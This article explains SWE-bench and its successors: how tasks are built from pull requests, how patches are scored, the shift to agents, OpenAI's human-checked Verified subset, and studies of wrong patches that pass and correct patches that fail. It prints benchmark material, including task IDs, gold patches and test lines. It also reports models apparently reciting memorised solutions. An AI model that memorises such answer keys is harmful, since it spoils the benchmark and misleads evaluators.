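# SWE-bench and its successors: benchmarks that test language models on real code repositories

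## What does SWE-bench ask a model to do?

SWE-bench is a benchmark for language models that write software. Each of its 2,294 tasks pairs a snapshot of a complete open-source Python project with a request filed by a user, usually a bug report and sometimes a feature request. The model has to change the project's code to meet the request. A grading program then runs some of the project's tests, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which every required test passes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark in October 2023, and its successors have since adopted the format. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, became standard in announcements of new models (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

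SWE-bench draws its material from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project there has a repository, which holds its source files, tests and documentation, along with every earlier saved version, called a commit. Anyone can file an issue, a written report of a fault or missing feature, on the repository's page. To propose a solution, someone opens a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. The changes take the form of a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove from which files and which lines to put in their place. Mature projects also have unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code and check the result, so developers can see at once what a change broke. SWE-bench depends on the open-source custom of submitting a fix with a test that would have caught the fault.

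### From single functions to whole repositories

Before SWE-bench, the usual test for code-writing models was HumanEval, a set of exercises from 2021. Each problem describes a small piece of code in words, the model writes it, and unit tests check it. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the answer takes a few lines. Such tests fairly quickly stopped separating good models from better ones. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 the best method solved 94.4% of HumanEval.

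Jimenez and colleagues objected that programmers spend little of their working day on exercises like these. Fixing a bug in a real project may mean searching a large codebase for the cause, working out how functions in different files depend on each other, or spotting a small error in somebody else's convoluted code. They kept the convenience of checking answers automatically by running tests, but set the tasks in real repositories.

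Research on automatic bug fixing is older than language models, but most of it dealt with an easier problem. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) points out that work on automated program repair assumes a test that already triggers the bug. A repair program can then try one change after another until the test passes. In SWE-bench, the model has to infer from a user's written description what counts as fixed, and the tests used to judge its fix are hidden while it works.

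### How merged pull requests become tasks

Jimenez and colleagues obtained every SWE-bench task by filtering the past work of human developers in three stages, so none of the tasks was written to test a model.

SWE-bench draws on 12 repositories chosen from a list of the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, on the reasoning that popular projects tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. These repositories supplied 93,139 pull requests.

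The second stage filtered pull requests by their attributes alone. It kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggested that the developer had supplied a test with the fix. A script identified resolved issues from phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, description or commit messages. The filter left 11,407 candidates. For each one, the script split the developer's changes into a test patch, which contained the edits to test files, and a gold patch, which contained the rest and served as the reference solution. The titles and descriptions of the linked issues became the task text. This text excluded discussion from after the pull request's first commit, which might give away the solution.

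In the third stage, the researchers installed each project as it stood just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. They discarded a candidate if any step could not be completed, if no test went from failing to passing, or if the first run produced the kind of error that Python raises when a program calls something that does not exist. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function that only the gold patch introduces, so a model could pass them only by guessing the function's name. After this stage, 2,294 tasks remained, about one for every forty of the original pull requests.

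The number of tasks varies widely across the 12 projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850, so a model's overall SWE-bench score depends considerably on its performance on Django tasks. Django, the algebra system SymPy and the machine-learning library scikit-learn together account for almost two thirds of the benchmark. The small web framework Flask supplies 11 tasks.

### The scoring rule

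A task has four parts: the issue text $P$, the codebase $C$ as it stood before the pull request, the tests $T$ and the gold patch $\delta$. For a test $t$, write $t(X)=1$ if it passes on codebase $X$ and $t(X)=0$ if it fails. The two runs of the third stage then define two sets of tests:

$$F=\{t\in T: t(C)=0,\ t(C+\delta)=1\}$$

$$G=\{t\in T: t(C)=1,\ t(C+\delta)=1\}$$

$F$ holds the fail-to-pass tests, which are supposed to detect whether the issue is resolved. $G$ holds the pass-to-pass tests, which guard behaviour that worked before. The model receives $P$ and $C$ and returns a patch $\hat\delta$ of its own. The verdict on that patch is

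$$r(\hat\delta)=\prod_{t\in F\cup G} t(C+\hat\delta),$$

with $r=0$ if the patch does not fit the codebase at all. The benchmark score, or resolve rate, is the average of $r$ over all tasks, written as a percentage.

A patch gets no credit if any counted test fails, because its score is the product of the test results. A test missing from the output counts as a failure. The grading program ignores tests that fail even with the gold patch, or that the gold patch itself breaks. If a patch does not apply, the program corrects for formatting errors by trimming surplus context lines and recalculating the line numbers, then tries once more.

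The gold patch enters the formula only through the two sets of tests, so a model's patch can score as well as the gold patch without resembling it. However, $T$ contains only the tests in the files that the pull request touched. A patch that fixes the reported fault but breaks something elsewhere in the project can still count as a success if no test in those files covers what it broke.

### One task from issue to verdict

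The task with the label django__django-11099 is about as small as they come. Django keeps its bug reports on a tracker of its own, and there Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, described a hole in the two checks that Django applies to new usernames, one for plain ASCII names and one for names in any script. Both checks used this pattern:

```python
r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

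Patterns of this kind, called regular expressions, describe which strings of characters are acceptable. This one allows one or more characters between the start of the string (`^`) and the end (`$`), each of which must be a letter, a digit, an underscore or one of the signs `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the very end of a string, so the pattern accepts a username consisting of "alice" and an invisible line break. Grosse proposed using `\A` for the start and `\Z` for the end, because `\Z` matches only at the actual end of the string.

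The developer who prepared the fix found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting and left the start alone. The gold patch, which OpenAI printed in 2026 in the course of showing that a model could recite it from memory, makes the same one-line change in each of the two checks:

```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The model gets the ticket's title and description and a copy of Django from March 2019. The ticket describes almost the entire fix, including which module to edit, so the hard part is making the change cleanly in both places.

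The tests live in a file that also covers Django's password rules. For each username check it holds a list of good names, which the check must accept, and a list of bad ones, for which it must raise an error. In an older release of the file, which the Linux distribution Debian archives, neither list of bad names has an entry with a line break, and the faulty pattern passes. Debian's *test_validators.py* from a release after the fix has one in each list. In effect the new entry for the ASCII check runs these two lines:

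```python
with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
    v("trailingnewline\n")
```

On the old code the check accepts the name, no error appears and the test fails. With `\Z` in place the error appears and the test passes. What would happen to several possible patches follows directly:

| Patch | ASCII test | Unicode test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `^…\Z` in both checks (gold patch) | passes | passes | resolved |
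| `\A…\Z` in both checks (the ticket's proposal) | passes | passes | resolved |
| `^…\Z` in the ASCII check only | passes | fails | not resolved |
| `\A…$` in both checks | fails | fails | not resolved |

The patch in the third row contains the sort of mistake a hurried programmer makes. It does half the job, so it gets no credit under the rule. A patch that silently removed the line break and then accepted the name would also fail, because the tests require the name to be rejected, as the ticket specified.

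In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, this task has three fail-to-pass tests, and the third checks the wording of a hint about passwords. The gold patch doesn't change that hint. The pipeline listed the test because its status changed between the two runs, presumably through some accident in how the tests ran or in how a script read their output. If the accident didn't recur during grading, a perfect patch would score zero. The pipeline built the lists of tests from the results of the two runs, and no person had checked whether each test belonged there.

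### How big the tasks are

Most tasks involve more code than the username fix, though the gap is smaller than the averages suggest. Jimenez and colleagues give these figures for the full set, counting only files that are not tests for the size of the codebase:

| | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the issue text | 195 | 140 | 4,477 |
| Files in the codebase | 3,010 | just under 1,900 | 5,890 |
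| Lines in the codebase | 438,000 | about 400,000 | 886,000 |
| Lines changed by the gold patch | 32.8 | about 15 | 5,888 |
| Files changed by the gold patch | 1.7 | 1 | 31 |
| Functions changed by the gold patch | 3 | 1 | 36 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 9.1 | 1 | 1,633 |

A few very large pull requests raise the means, but the typical task is to change about 15 lines inside one function in a codebase of 400,000 lines. For a newcomer to the project, much of the difficulty is finding that function.

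The last row affects how to read any score, because only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the rest, a single test decides whether a patch has resolved the issue, so the result is unreliable if that test is poor. The median task also has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but these already passed before the code was changed, so they can only show that a patch didn't break anything they cover.

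### The first results

In October 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Jiang and colleagues, in a survey they have updated to 2026, report that agents built on the model Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

No model of the time could process 400,000 lines of code at once. Anthropic's Claude 2 could process 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the version of GPT-4 in the comparison could process about a third of that. Jimenez and colleagues therefore added a search step before the model. A standard ranking method called BM25 compared the words of the issue with the words of every file and picked the closest matches. These went into the prompt along with the issue, short instructions and an example of a correctly formatted patch. The model then wrote one patch in a single response and could not open another file,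 run the program or look at an error message.

Under these conditions, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks (45 of 2,294) and ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. The low scores were partly due to the search. For almost half of the tasks, the 27,000 tokens of code that BM25 retrieved included none of the files that the human developer had changed. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens brought in more of the right files, but Claude 2's score dropped to 1.22%, apparently because the model had trouble finding the relevant code among the rest.

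SWE-bench also tests models in an "oracle" setting, which separates fixing the fault from finding it by including in the prompt exactly the files that the gold patch edits. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks, or 110, in this setting. With those files cut down to the lines that needed changing and 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.9%, so it still failed on about 94% of the tasks even when the prompt showed roughly where the fault was.

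Models also struggled with the patch format. A patch file has to state precisely which lines it replaces, and models had seen few such files in training. When given retrieved files, Claude 2 produced a patch that could be applied for only 43% of the tasks. Rewriting whole files instead lowered its score in the oracle setting from 4.8% to 2.2%.

The strict scoring rule explains little of the low scores on SWE-bench in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches from the oracle setting by their effect on the tests. Besides the 110 successes, 26 patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and 35 passed some but not all of the fail-to-pass tests. Full credit for these 61 patches would have raised the score only to about 7.5%. Of the remaining 907 patches, 471 changed none of the test results that count, and 436 broke working code without passing any fail-to-pass tests.

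### From one-shot patches to agents

In the 2023 set-up, the model could not try out a fix before submitting it, as programmers normally do. Jimenez and colleagues noted this and suggested that models might do better if they could run a fix and see the result first. Some of the same researchers then built a system that allows this, SWE-agent. The SWE-bench project page dates its release to April 2, 2024.

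Yang and colleagues define an agent as a language model that repeatedly takes an action in an environment and receives feedback on the result. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps a history of the run and stops it when it reaches its spending limit. Jiang and colleagues distinguish agents proper, in which the model chooses each next step, from pipelines, in which the model carries out steps whose order a human designer has fixed in advance.

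SWE-agent lets the model choose which files to read and gives it commands for searching, viewing and editing. The model can search for a file name or a phrase, and each search returns at most 50 results. When it opens a file, it sees 100 lines at a time and can scroll. An editing command replaces a range of lines and immediately shows the new text, and a syntax checker rejects edits that would make the file invalid Python. Yang and colleagues designed these restrictions because they thought models handle clutter badly, and their experiments partly support this. Performance fell when the window showed whole files, and it also fell when they switched off the syntax checker.

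In a typical successful run, the agent starts by either writing a small script that reproduces the reported fault or searching for the code responsible. It then alternates between editing code and running it, occasionally looking at another file. On the Django task, the agent would write a script that passes a username with a line break to the check, see that the check accepts it, search for the check's name, change the pattern and run the script again.

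With GPT-4 Turbo as its model, SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. The previous best was 3.8%, from Claude 3 Opus with retrieved files and a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo itself had scored 1.31% in that older set-up, so the same model did more than nine times as well once it could act and look at the results.

Two things changed at once here, the ability to act and the special commands. Yang and colleagues pulled them apart on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks:

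| Set-up on SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-4 Turbo | Resolved | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one attempt | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Agent with an ordinary Linux command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent with its own commands | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The bare command line accounted for more than half of the gain, and the tailored commands added the rest at little extra cost. Without a worked example in its prompt, the command-line agent's score fell to 7.3%. From this point on, a SWE-bench score measures a model together with its scaffold, so two scores for the same model can differ widely.

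More time would probably not have helped the failed runs. Each run had a budget of $4, and 93% of the successful ones submitted a patch before using it up, after a median of 12 steps. Yang and colleagues used another model to sort the 248 failures on Lite by cause. They first compared its judgement with their own on a sample, and the two agreed 87% of the time. In about half of the failures, the solution did not do what the issue required or did it too narrowly. In another 23%, one botched edit led to the next.

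An agent can run the project's existing tests and any scripts it writes, but it cannot access the tests that grade its patch, so it has to judge when the work is done. If it misreads the issue, its own scripts will test for the wrong behavior, and it will submit a faulty patch that passes every check it can run.

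## What did the human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, change?

A model can write a sound fix for an issue and still fail the SWE-bench task, because some hidden tests check for things the issue never mentions. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers look for such tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), this review removed about two thirds of the tasks they examined, and OpenAI made 500 of the rest into a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored twice as high on it as on the full SWE-bench.

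### SWE-bench Lite, the cheaper subset

The SWE-bench team had released SWE-bench Lite, the subset from the SWE-agent experiments, in March 2024, mainly to save money. At SWE-agent's limit of $4 a run, running the full benchmark once could cost more than $9,000. Lite has 300 tasks for testing and 23 for development.

A script selected the tasks using rules listed on the SWE-bench website. It removed issues that had fewer than 40 words, contained images or web links, or referred to other issues, pull requests or particular commits. The gold patch had to stay within one existing file and change it in at most three places. The script also removed tasks whose tests check error messages, then sampled the 300 from what remained. These are mostly self-contained bug fixes, from 11 of the 12 repositories.

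OpenAI considers Lite easier than the full benchmark, and the rules on patch size also suggest that it is, although the website describes Lite as preserving the full benchmark's difficulty range. On August 5, 2024, the best agents had resolved 43% of Lite and 20% of the full set. A script can recognise a short issue or a large patch, but it takes a programmer to notice that a test demands something unreasonable.

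### A task that was nearly impossible

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one measure of how well a model can act on its own, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable than it was, and in a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The task scikit-learn-14520 shows the problem. A user of scikit-learn had noticed that one of its text-processing tools accepts an option called `copy` and then ignores it, and asked whether there was something they had missed. A programmer might make the option work, or might decide that the behaviour was intended. The maintainers chose to phase the option out, and the test from their pull request contains, in essence, these lines:

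```python
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=msg):
    tv.transform(train_data, copy=True)
```

The test passes only if using the `copy` option triggers a warning that matches `msg`, a notice that the option has had no effect since version 0.22 and will be removed in version 0.24. The maintainers settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model isn't given. A patch will fail if it makes `copy` work or if it phases the option out with a differently worded warning.

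This task's prompt is underspecified, meaning it omits behaviour that the hidden tests check. The task also has an over-strict test, which requires an unstated implementation detail. Both faults cause false negatives, where the grading program rejects correct patches.

A third source of false negatives was software setup. Some projects were hard to install reliably, so tests could fail even when the patch was correct. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to build a new grading program that runs each task in a Docker container, which packages a project with the versions of other software it needs.

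### How the programmers screened the tasks

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for annotators. The 93 annotators were developers who knew Python but were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, so OpenAI gave them time to learn each codebase. They reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench, and three annotators labelled each task separately.

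Each annotator rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how prone the fail-to-pass tests were to rejecting valid solutions. A 0 or 1 meant at most a minor problem, while a 2 or 3 meant the task should be removed. Annotators also estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the fix, and could describe any other serious defect in their own words.

OpenAI then applied the harshest opinion. If the three annotators gave a task the labels $u_1,u_2,u_3$ for its text and $v_1,v_2,v_3$ for its tests, the task survived only if

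$$\max(u_1,u_2,u_3,v_1,v_2,v_3)\leq 1$$

and nobody had reported another major defect. One task that survived concerns a function in SymPy that crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue includes the few lines of code that cause the crash, and the test checks that the same expression now gives the right result.

The annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other defects, so at least 31% must have been flagged for both problems. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

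The 68.3% probably overstates how much of SWE-bench was unusable. If the three annotators had objected independently, each would have needed to object to only 32% of the tasks to produce that total. OpenAI thinks the filter is probably overzealous, and GPT-4o's scores support this. With Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed series of steps, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified. If it had failed every task of the kind the annotators rejected, it would have scored about 10.5% on the full set, so it probably resolved around 8% of those tasks.

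Easier tasks do not fully explain the doubled score on Verified. Annotators judged that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with more than 90% of the tasks in Verified. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each band of estimated time. A shift towards quick tasks alone would leave these scores unchanged, which is roughly what happened between the full benchmark and Lite. On Verified the scores within bands rose, most clearly in the two easiest, so the review did remove unfair tasks as well as hard ones. The size of this effect is less certain, because OpenAI ran each scaffold only once and because a clearly written issue makes even a solvable task easier.

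Annotators rated whether tests would reject good patches, but the review form had no scale for whether tests would accept bad ones. A low-coverage test, which checks so little of the request that an incomplete patch passes, would come up only if an annotator mentioned it in the free comments. Verified therefore did much more to address false negatives (good patches rejected) than false positives (wrong or incomplete patches accepted).

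### What the 500 tasks demand

Verified is mostly a test of small repairs. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the tasks for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The annotators' time estimates correspond well to the amount of code in the human solutions:

| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Average lines changed by the gold patch |
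|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not given |

The time estimates assume an engineer who knows the codebase, and may be too low even for such an engineer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had engineers fix six of the issues. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes each, but took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and METR's engineers may not have known the projects well.

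Bug fixes make up 87% of the benchmark, feature requests 9%, and refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 4%. Brand and Denain trace this partly to the original pipeline, which selected pull requests that resolve an issue and add tests. Such pull requests tend to be small and isolated. The human review narrowed the range further by removing vague requests, even though engineers routinely get such requests and could have handled some of them after asking a question or two.

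The tasks in Verified are concentrated in a few repositories even more than those in the full SWE-bench. Django's share rises from 37% to nearly half, enough to affect how to interpret a small difference between two scores. Django, SymPy, scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the plotting library Matplotlib account for more than 80% of the tasks, while the five smallest repositories account for about 8%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models often work on old versions of Python code that were probably in their training data.

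Some issues also suggest a fix, as the Django ticket about usernames did. Aleithan and colleagues had called this "solution leak" and counted it as a flaw. Brand and Denain disagree, because many projects ask users to propose a fix when they report a bug, so a model working on real issues will get such hints too. This is a good argument that the tasks are realistic, but a high score is still weaker evidence of diagnostic skill than it seems, because the user has already done part of the diagnosis in those tasks.

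Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small to medium issues in Python repositories. It would show little about whether they can design systems, build large features, or work in private codebases they have never seen.

### From 33% to 96%

Models came close to a perfect score within two years. Most of the figures below come from the developers themselves. The leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified*, on the AI tool catalogue There's AI For That, collects several of them, and R&D World (2026) took others from the developers' technical documents. The last figure is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

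| Date | Model | Resolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| By June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.2% | Brand and Denain |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | There's An AI For That |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | R&D World |
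| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic |

Progress slowed for a while. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Two major models released that month, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% and 80.6%, just short of the 80.9% record set in November. OpenAI audited the tests and searched for memorised solutions to find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It blamed the tasks and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

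Scores then started rising quickly again, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at 81%. Claude Opus 5 fails only 4% of the tasks, an average of 20 per run. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and OpenAI's audit found at least 82 that were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Opus 5 must therefore pass at least 62 of those 82 on average. Either many of them were more feasible than the auditors believed, or the model guessed or had memorized requirements that the issues did not state.

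Part of the rise since 2024 also comes from better scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with an ordinary scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% in Epoch's test and 57.6% in the developer's, which used Agentless.

To compare models on equal terms, the maintainers run a leaderboard called Bash Only, where every model works in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model only a Linux command line. According to the SWE-bench website, this scaffold consists of 100 lines of Python and reached 65% on Verified in July 2025. However, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, according to the site's page on Verified, because the model issues commands differently in each.

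Evaluators have not always used all 500 tasks. Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 but used the full set for later models. These omissions probably affect scores much less than the scaffold does. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks would change the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini by only 0.1 percentage points.

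### Who still reports it

OpenAI has asked other developers to drop the benchmark too, and R&D World's table has no Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some kept reporting Verified scores after February 2026. Alibaba published a score of 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May, and Steel.dev's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists results that Google, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI had announced for their models by then.

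Anthropic still reports Verified but gives it much less prominence. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) opened with a chart of Verified scores. The system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions the 96.0% Verified score in one line of text and omits it from the summary table, which shows three other SWE-bench variants. Some newer announcements leave out Verified altogether. The results table in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published by the coding-agent company Cognition on November 24, compares eight models on five other benchmarks.

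Epoch AI still runs Verified but now labels it "Flawed". The SWE-bench website still lists it and uses its 500 tasks for the Bash Only leaderboard. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats OpenAI's reversal as the most visible case of a wider problem and proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the unstated requirements behind the leaderboard's tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI had supplied part of such a trail in 2024 by publishing all its annotators' labels. Those labels show that every task in Verified, including those that OpenAI's auditors later found defective, had passed three reviewers.

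## How often do the tests give the wrong verdict?

Probably between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that pass on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. Roughly a fifth of the tasks have tests that can reject a correct patch. Both estimates are uncertain, mainly because many issues don't specify what a correct fix should do.

### Why pull-request tests make poor graders

Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm that a fix they have already written works and to detect later changes that undo it. Maintainers reviewing the request can also read the code, so they don't have to rely on the tests alone. SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge whether patches the developers never saw are correct. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weaknesses of the benchmark's tests to this mismatch.

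Low-coverage tests produce false positives, while over-strict tests and underspecified prompts produce false negatives. When an underspecified prompt is the cause, the prompt needs fixing, but the test may be fine.

The two errors push the score in opposite directions. If a model writes a correct patch for a share $p$ of the tasks, and the tests reject a share $\beta$ of its correct patches and accept a share $\alpha$ of its wrong ones, its measured resolve rate is

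$$s=p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha.$$

A score can therefore come out about right even though many of the verdicts behind it are wrong.

### Wrong patches that pass

Most of the work on false positives concerns models far weaker than today's. In October 2024, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues) manually checked 251 patches with which SWE-agent and GPT-4 had passed tasks in the full SWE-bench. It attributed 78 of these passes (31.08%) to weak tests. The agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests account for only part of that drop, because the paper also excluded tasks whose text gave away the solution. Removing only the 78 patches would have left a score of about 9%.

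Checking patches by hand is slow and must be repeated when a new model submits different ones. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o write additional tests, which anyone can rerun. For each task, GPT-4o received the issue, the original tests and an outline of the codebase. It chose where new tests belonged and wrote several dozen versions. The researchers ran these on the gold patch and on every agent's patch that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault.

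In the task seaborn-3010, for example, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values. The original test data has missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails in the ordinary case where only an x value is missing.

The new tests showed that 26 tasks in Verified had insufficient tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the grading program, which determines which tests passed from their printed output. In django-13710, one test's name and result are printed on separate lines, so the program recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as a test. More than half of the tasks in both Lite and Verified had faulty entries in their test lists. Most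 of these errors were harmless, but correcting them revealed 79 patches in Verified that should have failed.

These corrections changed rankings more than scores because the entries were so close that a few tasks could reorder them. On the Verified leaderboard of December 2024, 11 of 45 entries changed rank, as did 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's leading agent fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with an agent called devlo that had been 0.8 points behind.

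*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines all 877 passing patches from three agents that had scored between 53.0% and 62.2% on Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran every other test file in each project too. This step alone showed that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. One of these patches, for django-13279, wrote session data in an older format that Django's own function for reading that format could no longer decode. The project already had a test for that function, but in a file the benchmark doesn't run.

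They then built PatchDiff, a program that looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and prompts GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each such test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those 260 had passed all the developers' tests.

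A patch that differs from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the clear errors concerns sympy-22714. Creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was off caused a crash, with an error message about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which prevents the crash but also lets truly imaginary coordinates through. In matplotlib-25311, saving a figure to a file failed because of the figure's link to the canvas it was drawn on. The agent's patch removes the link and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded again, while the gold patch keeps the canvas accessible. The right behavior is unclear because the issue doesn't specify which of these the user needs.

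From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by 6.4 points (6.2 in their abstract). That estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The range is this wide because the issues omit details needed to judge those patches, so running more tests would not narrow it.

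The problem persists with stronger agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues retested the 30 best entries on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. For each change, GPT-5 wrote tests for surrounding code that the existing tests never ran. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches and, whenever one passed, added a test to catch it. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches (19.78%) and lowered scores by 14.56 points on average. UTBoost's tests lowered the same entries' scores by only 0.70 points.

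Some of those rejections are debatable. The issue in django-10973 is a request to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The gold patch first converts the password to text, and 25 agent patches that skipped this step failed a new test that used a number as the password. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords. They also found that their added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to the gold patch, and corrected those tests before reporting results.

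*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for caution, which is that adding tests that must all pass can lower the number of patches accepted from a fixed set but never raise it. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on where the new tests get their expected results, and here they came from the gold patch. The 19.78% figure therefore probably overstates the rate of plain errors, while PatchDiff's 11.0% probably understates it. None of these studies covers the models that now score above 90%.

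### Correct patches that fail

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI looked for the opposite error. It started from 138 tasks in Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that faults made 59.4% of the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had over-strict tests (which OpenAI called "narrow"), 18.8% had tests of behaviour the prompt never mentioned ("wide"), and 5.1% had other faults.

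The task pylint-4551 has an over-strict test. Pylint checks Python code for errors, and one of its tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user noticed that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. Given a parameter written `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`. There are many ways to build this. However, a test file from the pull request contains this line:

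```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The human developer had written a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. If a patch handles type hints correctly but puts the code in a function with another name, Python can't load the test file, so every test in it fails before checking any diagrams. The 2023 pipeline had a filter to discard tasks whose tests call functions that only the gold patch introduces, but it missed this task, and three human annotators later missed the problem too.

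The trouble with sympy-18199 lies in the prompt. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n\equiv a \pmod p,$$

meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The issue reports that the function misses the root $x=0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. Its example is `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Since 17 divides both $0^5$ and $17^2$, zero is a root, but the function doesn't return it. A programmer could fix this with a short check for the case where $p$ divides $a$.

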